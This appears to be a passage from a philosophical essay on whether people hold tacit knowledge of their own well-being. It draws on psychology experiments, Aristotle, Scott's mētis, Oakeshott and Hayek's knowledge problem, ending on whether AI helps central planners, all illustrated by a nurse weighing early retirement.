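In one experiment, researchers showed 43 female undergraduates five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones. About half wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest answered questions about their studies and career plans. Each woman then chose one in private to take home as a gift. Of the 21 who hadn't analysed their reasons, 20 took the Monet or the Van Gogh, compared with 14 of the 22 who had.

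About three weeks later, an experimenter who did not know which group each woman was in reached 40 of them by telephone. She asked whether they still had the poster, whether it was on the wall, whether they would keep it over the summer, how much they liked it and what they would sell it for. On a scale with the average at zero, the control group scored 0.26 and the group that had given reasons scored −0.26. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in fifty.

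Wilson and colleagues explain this result by which reasons are easy to put into words. The women wrote down about twice as many good points as bad points for the humorous posters, although hardly anyone in the control group wanted one. They then adopted the attitude their reasons implied, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two. Later the reasons faded and their old taste came back. The effect was strongest among women who had taken few art courses.

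By the theory, women who gave reasons and still took an art poster had nothing to regret, yet they were also less satisfied (−0.10) than the control women who took one (0.23). The groups are too small to make much of this, but that is true of most of the detail in the study. The jam experiment also seems not to have been replicated. FORRT's *FLoRA Replication Atlas*, which pairs psychological findings with attempts to repeat them, has no entry for it among the findings from its journal.

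A closely related effect has been replicated, though it was smaller. In 1990 Schooler and a colleague found that people who had described a bank robber's face after watching a video were 25 percent worse at picking him out of a line-up. Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered replication report*, repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories. When people wrote the description straight after the video and then did a crossword for 20 minutes, they were only 4 percent less likely to identify the robber. In a second round, with 22 laboratories, people did the crossword first and wrote the description just before the line-up, and they were 16 percent less likely to identify him. So putting a face into words interferes with recognising it, but the harm seems to wear off quickly. That would fit Wilson's idea that the reasons fade, and it suggests that Marta shouldn't sign anything in the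 hour after filling in a form about why she wants to stay.

The bolder claim that people choose better when they don't consciously think at all has not held up well. In one study of imaginary cars, each described by a list of features, 60 percent of people who solved anagrams before choosing picked the best car, compared with 25 percent of those who deliberated. A later experiment with almost 400 people found no such advantage, and about 60 percent chose the best option whatever they had done before choosing. The MIT Press Reader's extract also reports that when researchers asked people how important each feature was to them, most turned out to have chosen the car that their own stated weights favoured, which counts against the tacit view. People can apparently say what they want in a car when its features are listed for them, but this may not apply to a ward or a jam, which doesn't come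 as a list of features.

Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that most people can explain why they like a can opener, and that attending to a feeling without trying to explain it does not disturb attitudes the way explaining it does. The benefits office could therefore ask Marta how she feels when she pictures a Monday at home, and leave out the box headed "reasons for declining the offer". She would probably write about hours and money there, because those are easy to put into words.

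### Knowledge or just a reaction

Even if all these results were secure, the women who chose by feel may only have had reactions, which aren't yet knowledge of what is good for anyone. *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson et al., 2006) describes choice blindness, in which people receive something they didn't choose, fail to notice, and still give reasons for choosing it. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* recounts a version in which people picked their favourite jam, the experimenters secretly switched it, and the tasters then justified a jam they hadn't picked. The paper concludes that people seem to work out their preferences from what they believe they chose.

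This supports the claim that stated reasons are unreliable, but it weakens the claim about recognition, since a person who mistakes one jam for another has recognised little. The finding may hold only for choices that matter little, as Marta would notice if someone switched her job for retirement. But a defender of tacit knowledge still has to show that the feeling is about something and is usually right.

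The poster study comes closest to doing so, because the women who followed their feelings were happier weeks later. But 20 of the 21 had the same taste. An outsider who knew nothing about them could have given them all a Monet and done about as well, so the study gives no evidence that each woman knew something about herself that others didn't.

A better test would use things on which tastes really differ. People would rate them by feel, and the experimenter would then give some people their own favourite and others the most popular item. Everyone would have to believe that the items were assigned at random, because people tend to like a thing more once they have chosen it. If those who got their own favourite were happier a month later, their unexplained ratings would have contained information about them that the average rating lacked.

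Marta's sense of her shifts can be tested in much the same way. Suppose she writes down a forecast ten minutes into each of 200 shifts and records at the end whether she went home content or drained. If 120 shifts turn out well, someone who always wrote "content" would be right 120 times. If Marta is right 160 times, she is picking up on something real. The forecast might cause the mood, so it would help to look separately at days when the roster changed after she had written it. Ryle adds that a person who knows how to do something can also notice and correct lapses, which is why he denied that a well-drilled circus seal shows intelligence, however flawless its tricks. If Marta's forecasts became less accurate for a month under a new manager and then recovered, that would look like knowledge.

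The claim that she truly can't say what she goes by also needs testing, which is difficult. Newell and Shanks require that the questions concern what actually drives the judgement, come soon after it, and give her the same cues she had when judging, and that nothing, such as a wish to please, distorts her answers. A staff survey in December meets almost none of these requirements. By these standards, they find little convincing evidence that factors people can't report influence their decisions.

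In *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious*, a review of Newell and Shanks's book, the philosopher Aliya Dewey objects that the contest is unfair. One successful report proves that a person can report something, but no number of failures proves that she can't, because a better question might have worked. So a lack of evidence for unreportable processes is weak evidence that there are none. Dewey is right about the logic, but a planner needs to know whether anyone can get the answer out of Marta with reasonable effort.

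Her hesitation over the letter is the hardest case. She has learned what drains her over thousands of shifts, but she has never retired before. Her unease may come from thirty years of noticing what she can't do without, or it may be what anyone feels when opening an official envelope. She can't tell which by examining the feeling, and a single decision doesn't give her a series of results to check it against.

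### What behaviour gives away

A person who cannot say what guides her choices still acts on it. If the analyst who compared Marta's shifts with the staff lists could build a rule that was right 155 times in 200, the hospital would have acquired most of what she knows about shifts without her putting it into words. Mētis, the practical know-how that the planners Scott describes left out, has always spread in a similar way. Polanyi held that an art nobody can specify in detail passes from master to apprentice by example, so other people have always been able to learn tacit knowledge.

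How an outsider can learn what a person knows tacitly depends on which of Collins's three kinds of knowledge it is. An outsider can learn about the Thursday lunches by asking the right question, or by noticing that Marta never takes a Thursday off. Step counts and sickness records might reveal the tiredness in her legs. To learn how a nurse leaves without deserting her colleagues, an outsider would have to spend time on the ward, or study how many nurses have left and how the others treated them afterwards. By 2026 researchers were also trying to measure how much of their own preferences people cannot articulate.

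Behaviour shows only what a person has had the chance to do, so nobody has seen how Marta would live in retirement. It also shows what guides her choices but not whether it guides her well, as with the smoker and her cigarettes. But others can learn a good deal about the life she already leads. A student nurse who has worked beside her since the spring may well know by half past seven, before Marta has said anything, that she will go home drained.

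## Practical wisdom and mētis: living well as a skill

The student nurse learned to read Marta through practice, and many philosophers think that knowing how to live is a skill learned in the same way. If so, Marta may be unable to tell the benefits office what is good for her for the same reason that a cyclist can't write down how to balance.

### Aristotle on practical wisdom

In book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes practical wisdom (phronesis) as the capacity to deliberate well about what makes for a good life as a whole, not just a part of it such as health. He separates it from theoretical knowledge, which concerns things that cannot be otherwise and which a teacher can pass on by proof. He observes that a bright teenager can master geometry but nobody thinks teenagers are practically wise, because practical wisdom also concerns particular cases, which people learn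 only through long experience.

Aristotle also distinguishes practical wisdom from craft. A craft aims at a product separate from the making, so a house can be good even if the builder hated the work. Acting well has no separate product. An honest talk with a friend, for example, is already part of a good life. Aristotle adds that a builder who makes a wall crooked on purpose may be a better builder than one who does it by accident, while a person who lives badly on purpose is no wiser than one who does so by mistake.

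Aristotle also says that people deliberate about what promotes their ends, not about the ends themselves, just as a doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. Taken strictly, this would limit practical wisdom to choosing means. Jason Swartwood (2013), in *Wisdom as an Expert Skill*, sides with interpreters who think it also includes working out what an end amounts to in a particular situation. In his example, a woman learns that her dying brother's wife has been unfaithful. She wants to be kind and has to decide whether that means sparing him the truth or telling him gently. Marta similarly wants to be of use and has to work out whether that means seven more years on the ward or reading the post aloud to a sister who can no longer see it.

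Aristotle does not think everyone has practical wisdom. He holds that good character sets the right ends, and he calls a person who is efficient at reaching bad ones merely clever. So practical wisdom could be very hard to put into words, and some adults could still lack it about their own lives.

### Scott's mētis

Scott takes the word mētis from the Greeks, who attributed the quality to Odysseus. It is usually translated as "cunning", but Scott uses it to mean a wide range of practical skills for dealing with surroundings and people that keep changing. Mētis is most useful in situations that are similar but never identical. In a legend he retells, Squanto, a Native American, told European settlers to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. An almanac that recommends planting on 20 May will be wrong in the next valley, but the oak leaves open earlier or later with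 the local spring.

Scott contrasts mētis with episteme and techne, his terms for knowledge that people can set out completely in rules and teach from a book. Techne is a confusing choice because Aristotle uses the word for crafts such as medicine and navigation, which Scott thinks depend heavily on mētis. He illustrates the contrast with a ship's captain who can navigate any ocean but, when coming into port, hands over to a local pilot who knows that harbour's sandbars, currents and traffic. Much of what the pilot knows would be useless in another harbour.

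Mētis also differs from practical wisdom because its test is success at the task at hand. Scott asks whether the ship arrived safely and whether the poultice cured the boil. These tests don't assess whether the goal was worth pursuing. Odysseus uses his cunning to get home, but it isn't why he wants to go there. In the *Odyssey*, the goddess Calypso offers to make him immortal if he stays with her, but he chooses Ithaca and a wife who will grow old, a choice that a much less cunning man could also have made.

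Scott comes closest to discussing people's ends in his chapter on farming. Agricultural researchers assumed that farmers wanted the biggest harvest at the lowest cost, but a farmer might grow a crop for its straw, its taste or its place in a ritual, or because the family could eat it if the price collapsed. Scott writes that a farmer may misjudge his soil, but "we will not doubt the farmer's expertise in knowing his own mind and interests". In a note he adds that the farmer is the best expert on his own interests even when he isn't entirely sure of them.

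This is the best-judge claim again, and Scott offers no argument for it. The researchers did not know what the farmers wanted, but a farmer could have stated most of those aims in a sentence. Scott's cases therefore show that knowledge of ends is dispersed and that skill with means is often tacit, but not that knowledge of ends is tacit.

One could reply on Scott's behalf that mētis also covers ends, because it involves balancing them. Scott says that formal techniques suit activities with a single goal that someone can specify in advance and measure. A farm has many goals and their mix shifts from season to season, so a farmer may decide how much taste matters relative to yield only while planting. Similarly, Marta has been trading usefulness against rest for thirty years, every time she agreed or refused to swap a shift, without ever working out how much rest a given amount of usefulness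 is worth.

### Oakeshott's native language

The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott, whom Scott quotes, thought that all conduct depends on knowledge of this sort. In "Rationalism in Politics" (1947) he distinguished technical knowledge, which can be written down as rules, from practical knowledge, which exists only in use and is learned from someone who is using it. Cookery takes both, since a recipe is an abridgement of what cooks do, and a person can know every recipe by heart and still be unable to cook. Scott adds the example of an instruction in Chinese recipes to heat the oil until it is almost smoking, which only a cook who has already let the oil smoke can follow.

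Oakeshott applied the idea to morals in "The Tower of Babel" (1948). He distinguished people who live by consciously applying rules or pursuing ideals from those who have a habit of affection and behaviour, which they acquired as children acquire a native language, by living with people who already had it. A native speaker can tell that a sentence is wrong without being able to say why, and may never study grammar.

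The comparison with language gives good reason to think that knowledge of how to live is tacit, but little reason to think it is private. Linguists have written down much of what native speakers know but can't state, and one speaker can correct another. Driver (2013), in *Moral expertise*, also compares moral expertise with skill in a language, and treats a person as an expert only relative to a particular contrast. Marta may be an expert on her own life compared with a stranger in the benefits office, but less of one compared with her sister.

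Oakeshott conceded that a moral life made up only of habit can decay into superstition and recovers badly from a crisis. Someone who has always known what to do without thinking about it has little else to guide them when their habits stop applying, and retirement would end many of Marta's habits in a week.

### The argument that wisdom is a skill

Recent philosophers have argued that wisdom is partly tacit because living wisely is a skill and skills are partly tacit. Julia Annas revived the ancient idea that virtues are like skills, and others, including Swartwood, have since developed it using research on experts. The Jubilee Centre (2023), a British research centre on character, describes a split between academics who try to fill in Aristotle's sketchy account of practical wisdom and those who would rather replace it with a general ethical expertise.

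Swartwood's version starts from what wisdom is for. A wise person reliably makes good decisions about how to live, all things considered. To do that she has to recognise, and not by luck, which features of a situation call for which response, and how to overcome anything in herself that gets in the way. Firefighters and other experts do the same within their own fields, and he draws on research into how they manage it to list five abilities:

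- They see quickly, without deliberating, what to do.
- They can reason slowly when the quick answer is missing or doubtful.
- They can tell which of the two to rely on.
- They can manage their own feelings and motives well enough to carry the decision out.
- They know how to practise so as to improve.

Choices about how to live are similarly complicated and hard to carry out, so Swartwood concludes that wise people very probably need the same five abilities.

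Only the first of these is clearly tacit, and philosophers disagree about how much of a skill depends on it. Annas holds that a true expert, unlike someone with a mere knack, grasps the principles behind what she does. Stichter (2007) objects in *Ethical Expertise* that experts rely mostly on intuition and often can't give their reasons. *Knowing more than we can tell* defends a position between Annas and the philosophers who deny that skilled action involves thought. It holds that ethical understanding is conceptual but that people can put only some of it into words. Swartwood thinks intuition and reasoning both play a large part. On all of these views except perhaps Annas's, wisdom is partly tacit, but the tacit part could be small, or a good interviewer might be able to draw it out.

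Some of the best evidence that an interviewer can sometimes draw out tacit knowledge comes from nurses. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a study of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could spot babies with life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how. The researchers then asked them about particular incidents in detail and drew out a range of cues, some of which the medical literature had not yet recorded. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. After checking the cues with nurses at another hospital, researchers built a training course on them. An interviewer who asked Marta about particular shifts and holidays in the same way might learn more than one who asked what she valued.

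Swartwood's argument also has a gap if the subject is well-being. He assumes that the good life is the life of virtue, and his wise person is someone who reliably does what she should. But a nurse may be wise to stay on the ward through an epidemic even though she knows that staying is bad for her. Someone can be expert at acting well but a poor judge of what will make her own life go well. Cheng-hung Tsai has to answer related objections in *Wisdom*, about achievements that are bad for the achiever and evil achievements that are good for her. A separate skill of looking after one's own good is plausible, but it would need its own evidence.

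### Regular cues and quick feedback

Kahneman and Klein began with opposing views of intuition. Klein had admired fire commanders who usually thought of only one course of action, ran through it in their heads and found that it would work. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt strongly that he knew each man, but results from the training school showed that his assessments barely predicted how the candidates performed. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

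They treat skilled intuition as recognition, in which something in the situation matches a pattern in memory and the memory supplies the answer. This can work only if the surroundings contain regular cues to what will happen and the person has had enough chance to learn them, through long practice with quick and unambiguous feedback. Confidence can't replace these conditions, because a lucky guess and a skilled judgement feel the same.

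Much of everyday life meets both conditions. Marta has eaten lunch on perhaps six thousand working days, and each time she knew by three o'clock whether it had been too heavy. She has spent hundreds of evenings with the same few friends, and each evening left her cheerful or flat before she got home. If she takes on too many shifts, she feels it within the week. When she says that a certain friend is good for her or that she can't work four nights running, an outsider has strong grounds for believing her, even if she gives no reason.

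A person's skill at living extends only to results that she notices soon and can trace to a cause. She can learn from experience how a lunch will make her feel at three o'clock, but not what it does to her arteries. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the case of an early twentieth-century doctor who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands, and so infected them himself. Similarly, someone who is sure that a new colleague dislikes her, and so keeps her distance, may well cause the dislike she expected.

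Choices that people make only once fail, or nearly fail, both conditions. Marta gets one attempt at retiring and no clear result to learn from. Having a first child is similar, and some philosophers add that it changes the person who has to judge the result. Kahneman and Klein say that experts are often skilled at some of their tasks and unskilled at others, and they cite a review of professions that lists nurses among both the good performers and the poor ones. Marta's feelings about a shift and about the letter may be equally strong, but she has reason to trust only the first.

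However, she has already experienced some of what retirement involves. Suppose she once spent six weeks at home after an operation and was restless by the third week, although her sister visited every day. That is one cue, and she was ill then and knew she would go back to work, but it is relevant to what worries her.

Where cues are weak, statistical rules tend to do better than people. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgements with mechanical predictions. The mechanical predictions were better in 63 studies, the experts were better in 8, and there was no difference in 65. The rules did better largely because they used weak cues consistently. In another study, a researcher built a statistical model of each of 29 clinicians from that clinician's own diagnoses, and nearly every model then diagnosed new cases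 better than the clinician it imitated. A rule fitted to Marta's forecasts about her shifts might likewise predict better than Marta, simply because she is sometimes tired when she makes them.

This seems to favour the benefits office on the decision Marta finds hardest. But Kahneman and Klein also say that such a rule needs a body of similar cases and a reliable, measurable outcome. The office has the cases, but unless it asked the retired nurses how their lives were going, it has outcome data only on money and perhaps health. A rule that predicts either of those very well can still be wrong about whether Marta should retire.

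The philosopher Daniel Jacobson argues that wisdom is not a skill, because learning a skill requires feedback. A chess player finds out when she has lost, he argues, but people have no comparable way to find out whether they have lived wisely, and the approval of those around them often reflects only local prejudice. Swartwood defends his theory against this objection by suggesting that people get feedback when they reflect on whether their decisions fit their principles. That seems too weak, since a person's decisions and principles can fit together and all be mistaken. Jacobson's objection does less damage to the idea that looking after one's own good is a skill, because people feel at least some of the results.

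People can also get feedback before they commit themselves. Scott describes a forest engineer in Japan who builds one or two small dams in an eroding valley, waits to see what the water does, and only then decides on the next. Marta could ask for a three-day week, or for a month of unpaid leave to spend at her sister's, but some choices, such as having a child, can't be tried out first.

### Who has the skill

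Marta retires only once, but someone on her corridor retires every year, so a community can have the repeated experience that each of its members lacks. Scott's most striking example is variolation, which meant deliberately infecting people with material from mild cases of smallpox. Between 1 and 3 percent of those who underwent it died, compared with one or two in six during an epidemic. People in India, the Middle East, Europe and China practised it long before anyone understood why it worked. Scott attributes this to a pressing need, many people experimenting, plenty of time, and the sharing of results.

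Many people have also tried to work out how to marry, raise children or grow old, so families and traditions may well hold knowledge about these things that no individual could have found out alone. But people have fewer chances to correct a tradition's advice about retirement than its advice about smallpox, because everyone in a village knows who died of smallpox, while a retired nurse who drinks at home can hide it from her former colleagues for years. Tradition also doesn't help when nobody has had the relevant experience. Ramkumar (2026), in *James C. Scott on mêtis*, uses examples from disaster studies to raise the problem of people who need mētis and cannot easily get it. If a flood comes once in a century, there may be no one alive who knows what to do.

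If the skill of living belongs to a community, it is local but not private, and individual members can lack it. Scott says that mētis is not distributed democratically, and that guilds, certain classes and men in general have often kept some forms of it to themselves. If nobody in Marta's family lived long enough to retire, a colleague who retired five years ago, and so counts among Mill's competent judges, might tell the benefits office things that Marta couldn't. This weakens the best-judge claim but gives some support to the claim that nurses collectively know more than the office about how nurses can retire well.

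Even if knowledge of how to live well is local, that doesn't mean the community should decide how its members live. A family that knows how its members usually thrive can be wrong about a daughter who doesn't want to marry. Mill's objection to people who judge by general presumptions applies to relatives as well as officials.

The anthropologist Tania Li (2005), in *Beyond “the State” and Failed Schemes*, doubts that mētis exists apart from planning. She questions Scott's picture of an all-seeing state "up there" whose power spreads into places it has not yet reached. She also counts reformers, scientists and aid organisations among those who try to govern people. In *Governmentality*, Li describes government as the attempt to shape human conduct by calculated means, out of concern for the wellbeing of whole populations. If so many kinds of planners have been at work for generations, they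 have partly shaped local habits.

Several of Scott's own examples support Li's objection. Soviet farmers built an informal economy out of tiny private plots and time taken from the collective farm. Workers at the manufacturer Caterpillar had devised faster methods than the engineers' official ones, and in a dispute they hurt the company by going back to the official ones. Both groups developed their know-how in response to a plan they worked under. Mētis can also be recent. West Africans had surrounded maize with rituals and myths within about two generations of first growing it. Scott avoids the word "traditional" for this reason, and he admits that the Malaysian neighbour who saved a mango tree by setting black ants on red ones would have used a cheap pesticide if he had found one. Li's objection therefore does little to weaken his account of mētis, but it does more to weaken the hope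 that a planner could find out what is good for people by consulting local wisdom that states and markets have never influenced.

The same applies to Marta. The hospital trained her, she learned which shifts she could bear by working its rosters, and 58 seems early to her because the pension scheme made 65 the normal age to retire. None of this makes her judgement wrong. If the hospital raised that age to 68, its nurses would in time develop a feel for that too by watching one another try it.

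## Hayek's knowledge problem and whether it covers people's ends

Nurses who learn about retirement by watching one another use knowledge that none of them has alone, and nobody has to collect it for them. Hayek thought that markets do something similar for a whole economy, with prices taking the place of watching. It would help Marta if his argument against central planning applied to her life as well as it does to the metal trade.

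### How a price carries what its users don't know

In 1945 economists were still arguing over whether a planning board could run an economy as well as markets do. Hayek points out that everyone in an economy plans, so the dispute is over whether one authority should plan for all or many people should plan separately. He thinks the answer depends mainly on which arrangement makes fuller use of what people already know.

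Much of what people know is particular and short-lived. A shipper earns his living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent by knowing what happens to be for sale. A central board can't collect such facts in time, because they change from day to day. Hayek says supplies keep flowing because one firm steps in at once when another fails to deliver. The board also has to work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in place or quality, although those differences may matter for a particular decision.

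So Hayek wants to leave the decision to the "man on the spot". But that man knows little beyond his own surroundings, and he has to fit his plans to those of people he will never meet. Prices let him do this without knowing why a material has become scarce. He only needs to know how much harder it has become to get compared with the other things he could use.

Hayek's own example is tin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three firms buy 100 tonnes of it a week at $20 a kilogram.

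| Buyer | Tonnes at $20 | Tonnes at $30 | Tonnes if everyone loses a fifth | Value of one more kilogram after that cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannery | 50 | 45 | 40 | $40 |
| Solder maker | 30 | 28 | 24 | $50 |
| Pewter workshop | 20 | 7 | 16 | about $23 |

A mine floods, and only 80 tonnes a week reach the market. At $20 the firms want 100, so some can't get enough and offer more. The price rises to $30, at which they want only 80 in total. The pewter workshop makes 13 tonnes of the 20-tonne cut because it can switch most easily, by making brass cups instead. None of the three firms has heard about the flood. If a new factory had instead started buying 20 tonnes a week, the price would have risen to the same $30 and the three firms would have cut back by the same amounts.

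A board that knew nothing about brass cups might cut every firm's tin by a fifth. If each firm's demand follows a straight line, the solder maker would then pay up to $50 for another kilogram, while the workshop's last kilogram would be worth only about $23 to its owner. Both would gain if the workshop sold some of its tin to the solder maker. To allocate the tin as well as the price does, the board would have to know every firm's alternatives, and it would have to ask again next week. Hayek claims only that prices move tens of thousands of people in the right direction without anyone giving an order, not that prices get this exactly right.

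### Where Hayek brings in ends

The example is only about production, and nobody in it asks whether pewter cups make anyone's life better. Hayek does mention people's ends in the essay, when he says that only the individuals concerned know how important those ends are. But he uses this as a premise, and then gives examples about idle machines, surplus stock and roof tiles.

Hayek had argued for the premise a year earlier, in chapter 5 of *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). A board that directs a whole economy has to choose between steel for hospital beds and steel for ploughs, and so in the end it has to rank every need of every person. Hayek denies that such a ranking exists, because the welfare of millions "cannot be measured on a single scale of less and more". People in a free society have never had to agree on one, and he compares those who agree to a central plan without agreeing on its aims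 to travellers who commit to a journey together before deciding where to go. He adds that no one could compile the ranking, because no one can know how urgent more than a few other people's needs are. Since scales of value exist only in individual minds, he concludes that each person should, within limits, follow their own as "the ultimate judge of his ends".

This is weaker as a claim about well-being than it sounds. Hayek is explaining why nobody can rank Marta's ends against everyone else's. The benefits office would need such a ranking if forty nurses wanted early retirement and it had money for only ten, but it doesn't need one to work out what would be best for Marta alone. The phrase "ultimate judge" is also about whose view should prevail. Hayek explains it by saying that a person's own views "ought to govern his actions", and he doesn't say that those views are correct.

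Hayek also remarks in the chapter that people agree most easily on things that serve many different purposes, and this point applies better here. A planner who doesn't know Marta's ends can still offer her money or time, which she will need whatever those ends are.

In chapter 2 of *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek says that most of what he has written about means applies "also to those ends themselves". He thinks that in a free society a few people take up a new aim, others copy them, and it may become the aim of most. Nobody can tell in advance what another generation will find good or beautiful. The economist James Buchanan went further, claiming that people's ends take shape only as they choose.

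By then, though, Hayek had changed his premise. In 1945 he held that individuals know how much their ends matter and the planner does not. In 1960 he counted everyone among the ignorant, including the wisest and himself, and wanted people to be free to try things because "we rarely know which of us knows best". He said there would be little case for liberty if someone could know everyone's present and future wants. This argument doesn't need the best-judge claim, so it would protect Marta's freedom to decide but wouldn't support a claim that she knows the answer.

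Hayek also suggests that a society learns which ends were mistaken when the groups that hold them decline. This test has little to do with well-being, since a profession can thrive for a century while wearing out the people in it.

### Taxis, losses and a single head

Prices depend on what people are willing to pay, which depends on what they have. Suppose only one taxi is available. Marta would pay at most $12 to visit her sister, and a surgeon would pay $40 to get home from the golf club. At any fare between the two, the surgeon gets the taxi. The fare correctly reflects the shortage of taxis, but nobody could infer from it which passenger cares more about the trip. If Marta's pension doubled, she might offer $25, although the visit would matter no more to her than before.

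A follower of Hayek can reply that prices were never supposed to measure anyone's good. In *Epistemic problems in Hayek's defence of free markets*, the political theorist Jonathan Benson (2024) reconstructs the standard that Hayek used instead of adding up satisfactions, by which an arrangement is better if it improves a randomly chosen person's chances of achieving their ends. Prices meet this standard by helping people act on their ends without having to tell anyone what they are. A government that dislikes the distribution of income can change it and leave taxi fares alone. This reply seems right, but anyone who makes it must accept that prices don't communicate people's ends to others as they communicate scarcity.

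Purchases reveal little about people's ends either. Benson borrows the example of someone who buys cookies from a girl scout. The buyer may like the cookies, admire the scouts, want to look generous, know the girl's parents, dread upsetting her, or have several of these reasons at once. Hayek held that people's beliefs partly define a good, so two identical watches may be different goods if one is a family heirloom. Even with Marta's bank statements, the benefits office would have to guess what most of the payments were for.

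People also have nothing like a merchant's losses to warn them of mistakes in how they live. Marta's bank will write to her if she overspends in retirement, but she will get no such letter if she stops laughing. Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, describes a similar lack inside software companies. A developer may know that the system keeps users' data for 72 hours after they ask for its deletion. This may break a privacy promise, but it doesn't raise any price, and no cost appears until someone outside the company has been harmed.

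The best Hayekian answer comes from *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960). People learn how to live by trying things and by copying those who seem to do well, guided by other people's esteem as well as by prices. A freedom that one person in a million uses may therefore be worth more to the rest than a freedom that everybody uses. On this view, nurses as a group gain if some retire at 58, some go part-time and some stay until 70, even though a number of them will choose badly.

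But the gain from these trials goes mostly to onlookers. Hayek says that the benefits he gets from freedom come largely from how other people use it, which does little for a nurse whose own retirement went badly. A planner can also learn whatever the onlookers learn by asking retired nurses. Hayek's point is a good reason not to make every nurse retire at the same age, since there would then be nothing to compare, but it is no reason to distrust a planner who studies the results and gives advice.

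The hardest objection for a Hayekian is that Hayek was solving a problem between people. Tin had to have a price because the mine's owners and customers each had only part of the relevant knowledge, whereas Marta's ends, her memories and her sense of the ward are all in one head. Criticising the economist Joseph Schumpeter, Hayek says that one fact about values can follow from others only for a mind that has them all before it at once. Such a mind can work out the rest by logic. He also explains prices by comparing them to the values that a single person uses to fit the parts of a plan together. He assumes that a person can do this, but it is doubtful whether Marta can.

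Marta doesn't know all the relevant facts. Whether she would enjoy living next door to her sister depends partly on her sister's plans. She may also forget things she has learned about herself, such as how restless she was after her operation, until somebody reminds her. The pension she chooses at 58 has to support her at 85, but her older self can't make her an offer as the solder maker can to the workshop. These problems make the decision harder for anybody, and an adviser with good notes might handle some of them better than Marta would.

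The Hayekian argument is stronger when it rests on the number of lives someone must understand. Marta's sister has to understand only one when she gives advice. The benefits office may have 3,000 nurses, each with ends and promises that change, and giving them all one rule is a lot like cutting everyone's tin by a fifth. Hayek's problem is therefore a strong objection to uniform schemes, but a much weaker one to an adviser who has enough time for one person. Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman have since used Hayek's argument against planners who want to correct people's choices, and those planners usually work with rules for large groups.

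### Benson's criticism from inside

Benson argues that Hayek's account of ignorance undermines his own case for free markets. The problem arises from externalities, the costs that a deal imposes on people who had no part in it. When a factory pollutes a farmer's land, its owners and customers gain chances to achieve their ends and the farmer loses some. Applying Hayek's test requires judging how much each side gains or loses, which depends on plans and circumstances that Hayek says no outsider can know.

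A Hayekian therefore can't tell whether the market does any good overall when the damage might be as large as the benefits. Even when the benefits are plainly larger, a Hayekian can't tell whether a tax or a regulation would improve matters, since it would upset some people's plans too. Benson grants that anyone can see that climate change could do more damage than acid rain, and acid rain more than litter on a footpath. But a Hayekian can't make closer comparisons, and because almost every product involves some greenhouse gas emissions, the problem arises in almost every market.

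Benson considers the reply that it is then best to leave markets alone. He answers that this merely favours whatever already exists, since a country with a heavily regulated market would have just as much reason to keep its regulations. The economist Roy Cordato has suggested that an outsider can't even be sure whether something is a cost to other people. A man who keeps junk cars on his front lawn may annoy his neighbours, or delight them if they love old cars. Benson accepts this for some cases, such as classical music in the garden, but not for serious damage to health and property, where he thinks nobody needs to know people's detailed preferences.

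It is hard to see how a Hayekian could disagree about poisoned land, and agreeing means accepting that outsiders can know something about other people's ends. The officer at Mill's bridge had such knowledge. Benson's main argument also applies to Marta almost unchanged. Someone who believes that no outsider can know how well people's lives are going has no grounds for saying that people do better when left to themselves. They could still defend leaving people alone for the sake of liberty, as Hayek also does. But if they cite evidence that nurses who chose for themselves are happier, they admit that an outsider can learn something about nurses' good.

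### Whether AI gives the centre what it lacked

Hayek's argument depends partly on how much a central office can collect and think through, and computers have changed both. The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask what remains of it if AI can turn local knowledge into data. One of their examples is a café chain with a headquarters and local managers. A manager who owns her shop and ovens has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because she could still profit from the knowledge if she fell out with the chain. Headquarters can fit the cafés' decisions together, which the managers can't. With two cafés, central ownership is sure to produce more in their model if

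λ > 1 + 3α

where λ is the factor by which joint direction multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α is the share of that effort's value that she could realise without headquarters. If she could realise a fifth of it, joint direction would have to make her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

None of this helps headquarters while the knowledge of local tastes can't leave the manager's head. In that case the model favours giving her the ovens, which is Hayek's conclusion. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI weakens it by moving the manager's knowledge into databases and by raising the number of cafés that headquarters can handle at once. For N similar cafés, of which headquarters can handle K, the condition becomes

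λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten cafés and α still a fifth, joint direction has to make a manager's effort more than six times as valuable if headquarters can cope with only two cafés, but only about 1.24 times as valuable if it can cope with all ten.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig draw their evidence largely from retailing. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores by satellite in 1987 and let central managers choose what each one stocked. These are decisions about production. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also think that Walmart's systems can now spot a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream better than a local shopkeeper could, but that is knowledge of what she will buy, and she remains free not to buy it. If headquarters misjudges the cookies, it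 finds out from the unsold trays that evening. They say much less about ends. They grant that human preferences, especially unusual ones, are something machines "may always struggle to learn perfectly", though they expect such gaps to shrink. Marta's decision depends on a very unusual preference, since she is weighing a particular ward against a particular sister.

*AI won't fix central planning*, a reply from the Cosmos Institute, which supports technologists, mixes arguments about production with arguments about ends. Its production argument is about a bank manager who senses from a borrower's posture and way of speaking that something is wrong. It argues that a model trained on recordings of such meetings could use only what somebody had decided to record. That may be so, but it is easy to test by comparing how many bad loans the manager and the model each catch.

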